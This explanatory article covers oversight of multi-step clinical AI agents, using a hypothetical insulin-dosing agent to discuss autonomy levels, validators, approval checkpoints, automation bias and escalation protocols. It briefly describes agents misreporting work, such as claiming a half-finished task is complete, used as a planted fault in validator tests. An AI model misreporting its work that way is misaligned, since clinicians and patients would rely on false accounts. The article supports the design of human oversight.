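# Escalation and audit logging for clinical AI systems that act over several steps

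## Clinical AI systems that act before a clinician reviews

A clinical AI agent is software that pursues a goal in a patient's care by choosing and carrying out a sequence of steps. It may look up a laboratory result, change a prescription, order a test and message the patient before a clinician reviews any of it. The main controls on such a system are checkpoints, escalation and audit logs. A checkpoint holds a step at a fixed point until a person or an independent check releases it. Escalation hands a case to a person when a condition arises that the agent is not allowed to resolve itself. An audit log records, in time order, what the agent and the people involved did, for anyone who examines the case later.

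Computers have advised clinicians for much longer than they have acted for them. *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (Dinc and Ardic, 2026) traces the development from early programs that applied experts' if-then rules, through machine-learning models that produce predictions and risk scores, to agents. The older tools each perform a single task. A chest X-ray model, for example, returns a likely diagnosis, and nothing more happens until a person reads it. In an example from *AI agents in clinical practice* (Xu, Ko and Kvedar, 2026), an older tool returns a list of clinics to contact, while an agent retrieves the contacts, telephones the clinics and checks the user's calendar for a free slot.

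### How an agent works through a case

Many current agents run on a large language model, a program that produces text in response to text. Ordinary software around the model gives it a goal, some facts about the patient and a list of tools. Each tool is a defined operation on another system, such as fetching the latest laboratory result or modifying a medication order. The model produces a plan, then a request to use one tool, including the details that tool needs. The surrounding software carries out the request, usually in the electronic health record (EHR), the clinical software that holds a patient's data, orders and notes. It then returns the result to the model as text. The model produces the next request, and the loop continues until the task is complete or something stops it.

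A run is one complete pass through a workflow for one patient, from the trigger to the last action. Each step in a run can be a look-up, a decision, or an action that changes something outside the agent. Dinc and Ardic divide an agent's components into planning, action, reflection and memory. Reflection means checking the results so far, for example for missing or inconsistent data. Memory carries context from one step or visit to the next.

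Xu and colleagues warn that when each action depends on the results of earlier ones, errors can spread and compound before a human intervenes. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view in *Ethical Risks of Medical AI Agents and a Governance Framework*, a systematic review of literature up to June 2025. They added that several steps of tool use can obscure where information came from. Only 12 of their 58 sources dealt with agents in the strict sense, so the concern is based more on how these systems work than on counts of harmed patients.

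### What an order sets in motion

An order in an EHR is an instruction to other people and machines. When a clinician signs a change to a home insulin dose, the EHR updates the medication list and may send a new prescription to the pharmacy, where staff fill it. The patient sees the new dose on a label or in an online account. Clinicians and programs that later read the chart treat that dose as the current one. For a laboratory order, someone has to draw the blood, run the test, and read the result. Cancelling an order later stops only the steps that haven't happened yet, so it can't undo a dose of insulin the patient has already injected.

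*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of the field, treats drafting orders for a clinician's approval and placing an order autonomously as different levels of agency. The text of the order may be the same in both cases. Clinicians seem to make a similar distinction. For *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 physicians and nurses in Germany, who contrasted tools that assist a decision with systems that would organise the work itself. One theme was that the software could take over the action while the professional remained responsible.

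### Five levels of clinical autonomy

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) turns the distinction between advising and acting into a five-level scale. The *Journal of Medical Internet Research* (JMIR) published it in November 2026 as a viewpoint, a reasoned proposal rather than a study. The right-hand column below illustrates each level with insulin dosing.

| Level | Name | What it could look like for an insulin dose |
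|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | The software displays the patient's fasting glucose readings as a graph. |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | The software suggests 22 units, and a clinician who agrees writes the order. |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | The software prepares the order, which takes effect once a clinician approves it for this patient. |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | The software changes the order itself, within limits that a physician approved beforehand. |
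| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | The software manages the dose over months and adapts its approach as the patient changes. |

The argument rests mainly on two boundaries in the scale. One of them, the action-enablement boundary, separates A1 from A2. At A1 the clinician receives advice and has to build the order, which means reviewing the drug, dose and patient again. At A2 the order is already prepared and a single approval releases it. Liu and Liu therefore require the approval to be explicit, informed and specific to the case. The informed condition is the hardest to meet, because a clinician can explicitly approve forty prepared orders in a row, each for a specific case, without opening the charts.

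The delegation boundary separates A2 from A3. At A3 the system acts without anyone authorising that particular case at that time. Instead, a physician approved a rule in advance, perhaps months ago, for a whole group of patients. Other scales also mark this point. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* places its critical transition between advisory support and delegated execution. The three-level scale in *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) requires a clinician's review before clinical action at its middle level but not at its top level, where a person is involved only for exceptions.

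Different scales can use the same words for different things, so figures from one do not carry over to another. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills for Healthcare* (2026) classified 557 publicly available "skills", which are packaged capabilities that developers can add to an agent, and put 244 of them at a level it calls delegated execution. The skills at that level complete bounded digital tasks, such as producing summaries or assessments, and take no action in the outside world. On Liu and Liu's scale, most would probably be A0 or A1, rather than A3 as the term "delegated execution" might suggest. The study also counted skills that are available to developers, which does not establish that hospitals use them.

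Liu and Liu assign a level to a task and an action within a particular workflow, not to a whole product. The level depends on who or what has authority to execute the action and whether a person authorises the individual case. How strongly the output influences decisions, how far ahead its effects reach and how freely the system can change its own scope help describe the set-up but do not determine the level. One insulin product can therefore read glucose values at A0 and change doses at A3 in the same run. If a second clinic installs the same product but requires a nurse practitioner to approve every dose change, the dose change drops to A2, even though the code is the same. A single label for the product would either treat reading a glucose value as a serious matter or obscure the dose change by averaging the levels.

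Several other proposals take a similar approach. *ClinGuard* (2026), a governance framework for AI that coordinates care, grants autonomy for a specific combination of task type, care pathway version and hospital unit. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* recommends approval thresholds specific to each task. The American Medical Association's non-binding framework of October 2026 starts with the question of which clinical function the AI performs, for which patients and in what setting, according to Kallur's summary in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*.

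A higher level gives a system more authority but does not necessarily make it more dangerous. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a scoping review, warns against treating informing, recommending and executing as a universal ranking of risk, because the consequences depend on factors such as the task, the setting and whether anyone can reverse the action. Bad advice about a tumour can do more damage than an appointment that software booked by itself. Grading actions by the harm they could do is therefore a separate exercise. Liu and Liu also say that greater autonomy is optional and that A1 or A2 may remain the right level for a given task. They leave it to independent evaluation to establish whether different assessors would assign the same level to the same action.

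### A hypothetical case: insulin between visits

In a hypothetical case, a patient with type 2 diabetes takes 20 units of long-acting insulin a day. The physician has approved a rule for adjusting the dose between visits, which adds 2 units if three fasting glucose readings average above 130 mg/dL and none is below 70. An agent applies the rule in seven steps.

1. It reads the three latest fasting readings, which are 142, 151 and 139 mg/dL.
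2. It fetches the patient's kidney result and medicine list from the EHR.
3. It applies the rule. The average is 144 and no reading is below 70, so the dose should rise by 2 units.
4. It changes the insulin order from 20 units to 22.
5. It orders a follow-up test.
6. It messages the patient with the new dose.
7. It writes a note in the chart.

The look-ups and the calculation change nothing outside the agent. The dose change, the test order and the message are delegated actions at level A3, since nobody approves them for this patient on this day. The note can also cause harm, because later clinicians and other software will rely on it. In *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026), an interview study on agents in healthcare, one participant expected "terrible mistakes" if AI-written histories went into permanent records without human oversight.

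The fault is in step 2. The agent fetched a kidney result that is nine months old. An outside laboratory's system has a newer, worse result, but the agent searched only the clinic's own EHR. The look-up did not malfunction, since it returned the right patient's most recent result in that EHR.

Kidney function matters here because the kidneys remove insulin from the blood. The liver takes up much of the insulin the pancreas releases before it reaches the general circulation, but injected insulin bypasses that first pass, so the kidneys have to clear more of it. When the kidneys fail, each dose lasts longer and lowers glucose further. Failing kidneys also release less glucose during a fast, so the body has less available overnight. The danger is hypoglycaemia, a blood glucose too low for the brain to work properly, which can cause confusion, seizures or loss of consciousness, sometimes while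 the patient is asleep.

Three fasting readings are a small sample, and the approved rule has no condition about the kidneys, so the look-up in step 2 was the only point in the run where the agent could have found a reason for caution. The two extra units might still do this patient no harm. The readings are high, and a physician who had seen the newer result might also raise the dose, or raise it by less and ask for overnight readings first. But if the agent repeats the run with the same old result, it will raise the dose to 24 units and then to 26, while the patient's kidneys may be getting worse.

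*Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* (Liu and Liu, 2026) describes this kind of failure with warfarin, a blood thinner that needs regular blood tests. A patient with stable results is travelling when a test falls due. The agent postpones the test, continues the approved dose, reports that the last result was in range and closes the task. Each step is defensible, yet closing the task may delete the only reminder that the test is still outstanding. Liu and Liu, who also wrote the JMIR scale, count the age of the last test result among the signs of how much reliable information remains. They treat a missing current result as uncertainty, never as evidence that the patient is well. With the nine-month-old kidney result, current kidney function should likewise be treated as uncertain.

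### Why the final note is the wrong place to look

Suppose that a clinician reviews every note the agent writes. This one reads roughly: fasting average 144, no low readings, kidney function and medicines reviewed, insulin increased to 22 units under the approved rule, follow-up test ordered, patient informed. Every item matches the chart. A careful reviewer who checks the chart for the kidney result will find the old value, because the clinic's EHR holds nothing newer. To catch the fault, the reviewer would have to notice the date, suspect that another laboratory had tested the patient since, and ask, but nothing in the note gives a reason to do so.

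It also comes too late, because by step 7 the order has changed, the message has gone out, and the patient may take 22 units that evening. A follow-up test could reveal the problem, depending on what it measures, but only after the patient has spent some days on the higher dose.

Completing a run shows only that the agent could finish it. The trajectory paper cites a benchmark called PatientAgentBench, on which agents completed 93% to 100% of their tasks but scored between 32% and 88% on the quality of triage, the judgement of how urgently a patient needs care. These results come from a benchmark rather than a clinic, but the gap is wide enough to make a completion note weak evidence of sound care.

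A checkpoint would have to come between steps 3 and 4, while the dose is still 20 units. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* says that human oversight matters most before a high-consequence or irreversible action, and least as a nominal final review. The screen also has to show the kidney result with its collection date and source, because an approver who sees only "increase to 22 units under approved rule" and a button knows no more than someone reading the note.

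Escalation needs a trigger that works even when the agent has no sign that a newer result exists. A simple rule outside the agent can compare the result's collection date with an age limit that clinicians have set. Liu and Liu, in the trajectory paper, say that the agent should not be the only means of detecting a safety-critical problem, and this date check does not depend on the agent. The case then has to reach someone who can obtain the outside result. The system also needs a safe state for the wait, which defines what it does and does not do until that person responds. Here the dose would most likely stay at 20 units.

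The log prevents nothing on the night itself, but if the patient has a severe low a week later, an investigator will need to know which kidney value the agent used, when the blood was drawn, which system the agent queried, which version of the rule it applied and who had approved that rule. The queried system is easy to leave out. If the entry reads only "kidney function checked", the investigator cannot tell whether the agent missed the outside result, disregarded it or never had access to it, and each of those faults has a different remedy.

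### Use in late 2026

Agents of this kind are still uncommon in clinical care, and people supervise most of those in use. Prakash, Lind and Sisodia (2026), in *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare*, write that healthcare organisations are beginning to embed agents in routine work such as documentation support and early-warning monitoring, and Xu and colleagues found early deployments concentrated in administration. Of the 29 agents that Xu and colleagues list, 20 have no peer-reviewed evaluation, and none has reached a prospective study of its clinical impact. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare*, which covers more than 200 studies, also found that relatively few systems had been evaluated in real clinical settings. Mache and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that most healthcare AI remains human-initiated or human-supervised, and Yang, Liu and Liu (2026),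 in *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*, classify agents that work with little real-time review as mainly a future risk. None of these works gives a percentage for how much is supervised, and the list by Xu and colleagues cannot supply one because it includes only agents that operate under human oversight. Exceptions include a Utah pilot in which an AI system renews prescriptions, and UpDoc's system, cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, which gives adults with type 2 diabetes insulin-dose instructions within limits that clinicians set, according to Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*. Agents' performance gives some reason for caution elsewhere, since the best agent on PhysicianBench, a set of 100 long EHR tasks that the trajectory paper cites, succeeded on 46% of them.

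## Which steps should wait for a clinician's approval

A clinic can use an agent that sometimes errs if its most dangerous steps wait for a check before they take effect. Each check takes a clinician's time and can delay care, so the clinic has to decide which steps justify one. The decision depends on the harm a step could do and on how often clinicians notice when a step they are asked to approve is faulty.

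### How software holds a step

The first step is to remove the agent's ability to act directly. If the language model can send an order to the EHR itself, and the only safeguard is an instruction to get approval first, the safeguard fails whenever the model fails to follow it. In a design with checkpoints, the model can only submit a structured proposal that names the patient, the action, its details and the data behind it. A separate component holds the permission to act and checks the proposal against a set of rules. It then releases the step, returns it to the agent for correction, refuses it, or holds it for a person to review.

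*ClinGuard* describes one such design. A coordinating agent drafts proposals, and a validator puts each one through five gates in order. The first gate checks that the agent has permission for the action and for the patient's data. The second requires every claim to point to a source in the record. The third compares the proposal with the institution's policies, including any prerequisites and prohibitions. The fourth looks for gaps and contradictions. The fifth sets the level of risk and confirms that a named person owns the step and has signed it off where policy requires. If a proposal fails a gate, the validator skips the remaining gates and either asks the agent to revise the proposal or vetoes it and escalates it to a reviewer with a reason code. Every verdict, including approval, goes into a decision record.

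The validator works mainly by fixed rules, so the same proposal on the same data gets the same verdict each time. These rules need measurable criteria, so "haemodynamic instability" might become a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg for more than 15 minutes. If a fact appears only in free text, a separate program extracts it with a confidence score, and a low score leads to revision or escalation, never to approval. If the validator can't verify the policy version or write to its log, it authorises nothing. This protects patients from unchecked actions, but it also means the agent stops working when the validator is down.

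ClinGuard would not let the insulin agent run as it does in the example. High-risk clinical orders remain drafts until a clinician signs them, and the framework's highest level of autonomy covers only low-risk administrative actions. A policy at the third gate could also require a kidney result from, say, the past three months. The nine-month-old value would then fail, even if the validator had no record of the newer result from an outside laboratory. But someone has to write that policy, because otherwise the old result would pass as evidence, since it is real and its source can be traced.

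So far the researchers have tested ClinGuard only in bench tests. They took a fixed set of 300 proposals for moving hospital patients to skilled nursing facilities, 200 from synthetic patients and 100 from de-identified hospital records, and damaged each one in five ways, such as inventing a policy identifier or reporting a half-finished task as complete. A catch counted only if the right check fired on the damaged proposal and not on the original. By that measure, the validator caught 91.1% of the faults in the synthetic set and 87.4% in the hospital records. The checks took only about a tenth of a second in transactions that lasted around 25 seconds.

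The researchers derived the faults from the gates' own rules, so those catch rates show that the gates work as designed. Naturally occurring errors may look quite different. None of the transactions reached approval, partly because the records lacked forms that the policies require, so the test could not measure how often the validator lets sound proposals through. That rate matters because a validator that blocks everything would be safe but useless. The paper reports no use in live care, and the connection for writing to a commercial EHR exists only as a specification.

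*Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (Xu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) fixes the checkpoints in advance on a map of the care pathway. Each point on the map specifies its inputs, its outputs, a fallback and any human review it needs, and the agent can move only along the map's connections. In the paper's osteoporosis example, software estimates a patient's risk from a routine CT scan. If the risk is high, it runs tools for education, diagnosis and fracture risk in parallel, and another tool combines the results into a proposed treatment pathway. The run then stops until a clinician confirms, changes or rejects the proposal. It also stops if an input is unregistered or a move is not on the map.

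For the insulin agent, the only route on such a map from the calculation in step 3 to the order in step 4 would pass through a review. That makes the checkpoint hard to bypass, but the people who draw the map have to foresee the dangerous points. The Clinical Harness is so far only a proposed architecture. Xu, Bao and colleagues state that the nine osteoporosis tools illustrate the design and are not validated modules already in use, and they report no test of the whole system.

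### Choosing where to put a checkpoint

Both designs leave the clinic to decide which steps need a person. That decision should consider how severe the harm could be, whether anyone could undo it, how soon it would follow, and whether a later step would reveal the mistake. If an agent books an appointment at the wrong time, the harm is usually small, and a receptionist or the patient will probably notice and rebook it. Severity alone doesn't determine whether a step should wait for approval. An agent that books a cancer patient's follow-up scan for twelve months ahead instead of three could do great harm, but anyone who notices in the first several weeks can move the date, so a review a few days later is soon enough. A review that late wouldn't help with an insulin dose that the patient will inject tonight.

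*A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* provides a four-tier severity scale that describes what could happen if the agent is wrong.

- R0, administrative and operational: the harm is mainly to workflow, compliance, privacy or logistics, with little direct effect on patient safety.
- R1, patient-facing information: the patient may be misinformed or manage an illness less well, but the output does not directly drive clinical decisions.
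- R2, clinical decision support: the error may influence diagnosis, triage or treatment, even when a clinician signs off.
- R3, direct or time-critical: the error may cause immediate harm through an intervention or an urgent action.

The highest plausible harm in the intended workflow determines the tier, so the insulin run as a whole is R3. The survey presents the tiers as a practical way to organise oversight, not as a regulatory classification. Its autonomy scale uses "A3" to mean full autonomy, unlike Liu and Liu's scale.

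Assigning an R0 label takes some care. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, a teaching text, describes an agent that handles prior authorisation, the insurer's approval that some treatments need in advance. The work is administrative, but the agent interprets clinical data, matches it to the insurer's criteria and submits a determination without a clinician reviewing the case. If it misreads the chart, the patient may wait weeks for a drug.

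If a clinic labels the whole insulin run R3, it knows to be strict but not at which steps to intervene. The table below therefore applies the tiers and the other three properties to each step. The assignments are illustrative, and a different clinic could reasonably change some of them.

| Step | Tier | What an error could do, and when | Can someone undo it? | Would a later step catch it? | Control |
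|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read glucose values | R2 | Leads to a wrong dose in step 3 | Yes, until step 4 | Not reliably | Automatic check of patient, dates and units |
| 2. Fetch kidney result and medicines | R2 | Hides a reason for caution | Yes, until step 4 | No, later steps reuse the same data | Automatic age limit on the result |
| 3. Apply the dosing rule | R2 | Gives a wrong dose | Yes, until step 4 | Yes, if separate software repeats the sum | Automatic recalculation |
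| 4. Change the insulin order | R3 | Low glucose, possibly the same night | Only before the patient injects | A follow-up test might, days later | Clinician's approval |
| 5. Order a follow-up test | R2 | Delays discovery of a problem by days or weeks | Yes, before the blood draw | A missing test may leave no sign | Automatic, with a check that a result arrives |
| 6. Message the patient | R3 | The patient injects a wrong dose that evening | A correction may come too late | No | The same approval as step 4 |
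| 7. Write the note | R2 | Misleads clinicians for months | Yes, but others may already have relied on it | Perhaps, if a reader opens the sources | No hold, with a label that software wrote it |

A step's tier depends on what the step does in this particular run. If the message in step 6 only reminded the patient of an appointment, it would be R0, and if it gave general advice on storing insulin, it would be R1. It is R3 here because the patient will act on the number in it.

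Steps 4 and 6 should share one approval that releases both or neither. If a clinician approved the order but the message stayed in a queue, the EHR would show 22 units while the patient kept injecting 20. If the message went out before the order was approved, the patient would take 22 units without an order for that dose.

How soon harm could occur also matters when the system waits for approval. This patient's fasting readings average 144 mg/dL, so another day or two on 20 units carries little risk. If a patient has sepsis, leaving an antibiotic order unreviewed for three hours could do more harm than the error the review was meant to catch.

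### How errors accumulate over a run

The table includes controls on the look-ups as well as on the dose change because small error rates at each step add up over a run. If each of the seven steps is right 99% of the time, and an error at one step doesn't affect the chance of an error at another, the probability that all seven are right is 0.99⁷, or about 0.932. About 6.8% of runs would therefore contain at least one error. To keep that share below 1%, each step would have to be right about 99.86% of the time. If the agent ran every week for a year, about 97% of patients would experience at least one error, though many of the errors would be trivial.

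The formula assumes that steps err independently, but often they don't. In the insulin run, a single old kidney result leads to errors in the calculation, the order, the message and the note. When errors cluster like this, fewer runs go wrong than the formula predicts. In the extreme case, where each step still errs in 1% of runs but all seven err in the same runs, only 1% of runs contain any error. Each of those runs contains seven errors, however, and they are harder to spot because the steps are consistent with one another.

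The 6.8% can also be too low because it includes only errors within steps. Xu, Bao and colleagues point out that clinical risk often arises between steps. Two models may assume different units, patient populations or thresholds, so a sequence of individually accurate outputs can lead to an unsafe pathway. A tester who examined the insulin agent one step at a time might mark all seven steps as correct and miss such a mismatch.

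The error will also recur in later runs until a newer result reaches the clinic's EHR. A second check helps only if it can fail in a different way from the first. Another language model reading the same EHR would find the same outdated value, but an age limit on results would reject it.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much an approval before step 4 can help. With independent errors at 1% a step, about 3% of runs already contain an error by then. If the clinician catches 90% of those runs, 0.3% of all runs go on to change a dose on a faulty basis, compared with 2.1% if the clinician catches 30%. The checkpoint's value depends almost entirely on this catch rate, which researchers can measure.

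### Approvals that go stale, and approvals in batches

An approval applies to a proposal and to the patient's condition as recorded at the time. Suppose a physician approves the 22 units at 9 a.m. and the software is due to release the order at 6 p.m. At 11 a.m., the patient uploads a new fasting reading of 62 mg/dL. The rule forbids an increase after any reading below 70, so the approval no longer fits the patient, but the software still records it as valid.

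*ClinGuard* deals with this by tying each step to a snapshot of the data. The software computes a hash of the snapshot, a short string that changes if any of the data changes, and binds the proposal to that hash. The validator's authorisation covers only one exact action under the policy versions then in force. Out-of-date patient data was one of the five faults in the bench test. The snapshot contains only the data needed for the purpose, because clinicians would soon look for a way round an approval that lapsed whenever someone corrected a telephone number. The method can detect changes only in data that reaches the system, so it would detect the new glucose reading but not the kidney result in the outside laboratory.

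The Clinical Harness sets rules for how long each output remains valid, whether a newer output can replace it, and which disagreements a clinician has to resolve. Because these rules are in the pathway rather than in the language model's instructions, a clinic can test them before any patient is involved.

Standing rules at level A3 can become outdated over months. A physician who approved the insulin rule in March based that decision on the patients and guidelines at the time. By October, a patient's kidney function may have worsened while the approval remains in force, and no single run looks unusual. An expiry date on the rule, or on a patient's inclusion in it, would force someone to reassess the decision.

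A single "approve all" button for forty patients' dose changes saves time, but it replaces forty judgements with one. At the error rate above, a batch of forty would contain on average one proposal resulting from a fault. Reading the batch properly would take the physician twenty minutes, at half a minute per proposal, and the screen would not show whether the physician had done so. A clinic can forbid such batches and still let clinicians approve the order and the message for one patient together. This is much safer because the clinician reads one chart and makes one decision with two parts.

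### How often clinicians catch flawed output

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept machine output that they should reject. Biro and colleagues (2025) looked for it in a task similar to step 6 of the insulin run. They gave 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore and Washington area 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply (PCMED Project, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*). Four of the drafts contained errors. The researchers checked whether the physicians' edits removed the errors before they "sent" the replies.

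In a small simulated study of 20 physicians reviewing drafted replies to patients, all but one sent at least one reply that contained an error, according to Medical Economics' *pros and cons of ai patient portal messages*. The medical reference service epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to deal adequately with the errors, which corresponds to a catch rate of roughly 25% to 35%. Physicians may take less care than usual when they know that no real patient will read a reply, but interruptions in a real inbox could also cause them to miss errors. The result is relevant here because the errors went through even though the drafts waited for the physicians, who could edit them freely.

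Showing the evidence beside the proposal is a partial remedy. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries, who each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. The physicians first answered alone, then saw the answer from CORA, a language-model system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. They judged whether the citations supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 736 decisions, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

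When a physician's initial answer was right and CORA's was wrong, physicians who saw no support for CORA's answer in the citations kept their own in 23 of 25 cases (92%). Those who thought a citation supported CORA's answer kept their own in only 8 of 23 (34.8%). These numbers are small, and the physicians' own ratings defined the two groups, so someone already inclined to accept CORA's answer may have judged its citation generously. Chanda and colleagues do not regard the overall pattern as blind deference, since the physicians resisted wrong advice in 64.6% of the cases where they had been right.

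A clinician approving the insulin dose would face the more dangerous of those two situations, because the nine-month-old kidney result is a real value from the patient's own chart and appears to support the increase. The dermatologists also had the advantage of committing to an answer before they saw CORA's, whereas an approver at a checkpoint usually sees the proposed dose first.

Other trials suggest that this is not limited to dermatology or to citations. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) cites a randomised trial in *NEJM AI*, by Qazi and colleagues, of automation bias in physicians trained in AI literacy. Such training is another common suggestion and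 may make reviewers more sceptical, but it can't give them a laboratory result that is missing from the screen.

The evidence is mixed. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial of software that reads lung tissue slides. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. Pathologists adopted the wrong output and lost accuracy as a result in only 12 of those readings, or one in ten, which is far better than the physicians did with the drafted messages. Another 477 readings changed from wrong to right. The pathologists could see the slide, which was the same evidence the software had used, and reading slides is their daily work. Someone who approves an insulin dose from a summary the agent wrote does not see the evidence the agent used.

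### A structured task for the reviewer

If the quality of review depends so much on what the reviewer sees and does, the design of the approval screen is part of the safeguard. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested a design that gives the reviewer a specific task. The system, g-AMIE, is a version of Google's diagnostic agent AMIE that interviews patients by text but may not give them a diagnosis or individual treatment advice. A second agent checks every reply for such advice before the patient sees it, because the researchers thought that instructing the first agent not to give it was an insufficient safeguard.

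After the interview, g-AMIE writes a note in the format physicians already use, with separate sections for what the patient reported, the objective findings, the assessment and the plan. It also drafts a message to the patient. A primary care physician reviews both in what the researchers call a clinician cockpit, which they designed with ten outpatient physicians. The cockpit shows the original conversation on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. The physician can edit each section of the note and must either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. The patient receives no individual medical advice before the physician makes that choice.

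The researchers tested the arrangement on 60 scenarios with patient actors. Twenty experienced physicians reviewed the cases without knowing whether g-AMIE or a clinician had conducted the interview, and independent physicians rated the results. The reviewers accepted g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios. Raters judged the overall quality of the reviewed case favourably in 68.3% of g-AMIE's scenarios, compared with 35.0% for early-career physicians and 43.3% for nurse practitioners and physician assistants working under the same restrictions. Oversight took about 40% less of a physician's time than complete consultations by text did in an earlier study.

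The reviewers' edits improved the quality of g-AMIE's diagnoses in about 4 of the 60 scenarios and reduced it in about 13. The raters also found that in most cases the reviewers had not edited the notes appropriately. A good screen and an experienced reviewer therefore did not guarantee a useful correction, and the reviewer could make things worse when the software already outperformed its comparison groups. However, Vedadi and colleagues did not plant errors in the drafts, so the study can't show how many serious faults reviewers using the cockpit would have caught. They also caution that the set-up did not replicate existing clinical practice and probably underestimates what clinicians can do.

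Two features would carry over to the insulin agent: showing the source material beside the proposal and offering a workable alternative to approval. A physician who can only click "approve" or "reject" may approve a slightly doubtful dose, because rejecting it leaves the patient with high readings and the physician with more work. A third button that orders a new kidney test and keeps the dose at 20 units until the result arrives would make it almost as easy to wait as to approve.

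### Approve every consequential step, or fewer of them

Some clinicians and designers want a person to approve every consequential step in advance. g-AMIE does this for advice to patients, holding every diagnosis and recommendation until a physician approves it. The case for advance approval is strongest when an action can't be undone, such as injecting insulin. Advance approval also keeps a licensed professional answerable for each decision, as medicine already does for diagnosis and treatment. Even weak review can be worth having. In the simulation by Biro and colleagues, about five to seven of the 20 physicians dealt adequately with an error, and each of them would have spared a patient a misleading reply.

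It is also hard to know in advance which steps are safe to run without approval. The insulin run went wrong at "fetch the latest kidney result", a step few people would put on a list of dangerous actions.

The argument against requiring approval for every step is that clinicians who face many approvals start to treat them as a formality. A clinic with 200 patients on the insulin agent would have to give 1,400 approvals each time the agent ran for everyone if all seven steps waited, and 200 if only the dose change and its message did. For most of the extra 1,200, a clinician would be confirming that a number had been read correctly, which software can do better. *ClinGuard* makes a related argument for automatic validation, that human review depends on attention, often leaves no structured rationale and is vulnerable to automation bias.

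Review work can pile up quickly, as it has with AI-drafted messages. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the EHR logs of 75 health professionals at a large health system in New York City. The professionals used 19.4% of the drafts. The software wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that received no response, and the researchers concluded that this added to the burden of review. An unused draft does not harm a patient, but a clinician who learns that most of what the software presents can be ignored is likely to ignore important items too.

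Several studies show that clinicians often miss faults in AI output, but none of those described here compared a workflow with many approvals against one with few. The claim that fewer checkpoints protect patients better is therefore plausible but remains an inference. Clinics also can't look up how many approvals to require because, according to Yang and colleagues, existing governance frameworks do not clearly define how oversight should scale with autonomy or what level of review remains meaningful.

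For the insulin agent, the case for fewer approvals is still stronger, provided that an automatic check replaces each approval the clinic removes. Supporters of fewer approvals sometimes leave out this condition. A physician has a better chance of stopping this run with one approval at the dose change, where the screen shows dated sources and the software has already checked the kidney result against an age limit, than with seven approvals that each show one line of a plan. Dropping the other six without adding checks only saves time. A person should approve any step whose harm would be severe, fast and impossible to undo, even if the catch rate is poor, because a catch rate of 30% still prevents some injuries.

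The clinic can also measure its own catch rate instead of relying on one from a simulation. ClinGuard raises an alarm if its validator starts to approve everything although the policies have not changed, and the clinic could set a similar alarm for clinicians' approvals. A month without refusals might mean that the agent was right every time or that nobody was reading the proposals. The clinic could help distinguish these cases by occasionally planting a proposal with a known fault, which the software would block after the clinician's decision.

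## When the system must stop and call a person

Every run stops at a checkpoint, whether or not anything is wrong, but it escalates only if something in that run triggers it. The insulin agent might finish forty runs without calling anyone, then stop during the forty-first because the patient's glucose readings have not arrived. A clinic that used only checkpoints would have to foresee every step where trouble could arise, while one that used only escalation would depend on its rules to detect trouble as it happened.

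An agent that can't safely finish a case can escalate it, ask for a missing fact, or decline to answer. Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) distinguish these three responses in *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents*. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) likewise separates a request for more information from a referral to a clinician. If the insulin agent asks for another glucose reading, the run stays open and may still finish. If it declines to act and tells nobody, the patient may spend weeks on a dose that needs changing. If it escalates, the case goes to someone with the authority to settle it.

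### The parts of an escalation protocol

A protocol has to settle more than when to call. The table shows eight parts, with illustrative choices for the insulin agent.

| Part | What it settles | Insulin example |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The condition that starts the escalation | The latest kidney result is more than three months old |
| Recipient | The role that receives the case, and who fills it today | The nurse practitioner on duty for diabetes patients |
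| Urgency | How quickly someone has to look | The same working day |
| Handover | What the recipient sees | The readings, the proposed dose, the kidney result with its date and source, and the question to answer |
| Deadline | How long the case may wait for someone to take it | Two hours |
| Next person | Who receives it after the deadline | The supervising physician, then the on-call physician |
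| Safe state | What happens in the meantime | The dose stays at 20 units and no dose message goes out |
| Confirmation | What counts as someone having taken the case | The nurse practitioner accepts it by name |

The system should escalate to a person on duty, because a message to "the diabetes team" can go unread in a shared inbox when everyone assumes a colleague is checking it. *ClinGuard* requires every care pathway to have a named owner and an escalation route, and its registry rejects any specification that lacks either.

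Escalations need to be graded by urgency. Dinc and Ardic describe a hypothetical agent that monitors patients on warfarin. Critical blood results trigger an immediate notice, and borderline ones trigger a scheduled review. If both triggered the same page, clinicians would soon learn that most pages can wait.

The handover should include a specific question, such as "Has this patient had a kidney test elsewhere since January?" Automation bias already makes the recipient likely to approve whatever the agent proposed, and a request to "please review" encourages this. Ordinary software can also copy the readings and dates directly from the record, so the recipient sees them even if the agent's summary omits them.

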